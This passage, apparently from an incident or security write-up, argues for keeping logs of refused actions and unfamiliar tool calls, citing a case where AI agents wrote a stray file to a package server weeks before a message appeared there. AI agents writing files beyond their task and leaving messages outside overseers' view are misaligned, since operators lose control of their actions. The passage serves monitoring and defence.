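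To find threats missing from its threat model, a firm needs to keep some records that no current rule uses. The first known case of agents writing a stray file to the package server was on 20 April, about three weeks before the first message appeared there. OpenAI's investigators could trace it only because a record of the file had survived. For the document agent, that is a reason to keep records of refused actions and unfamiliar tool calls for a limited period, even if the threat model gives no reason to look at them yet.
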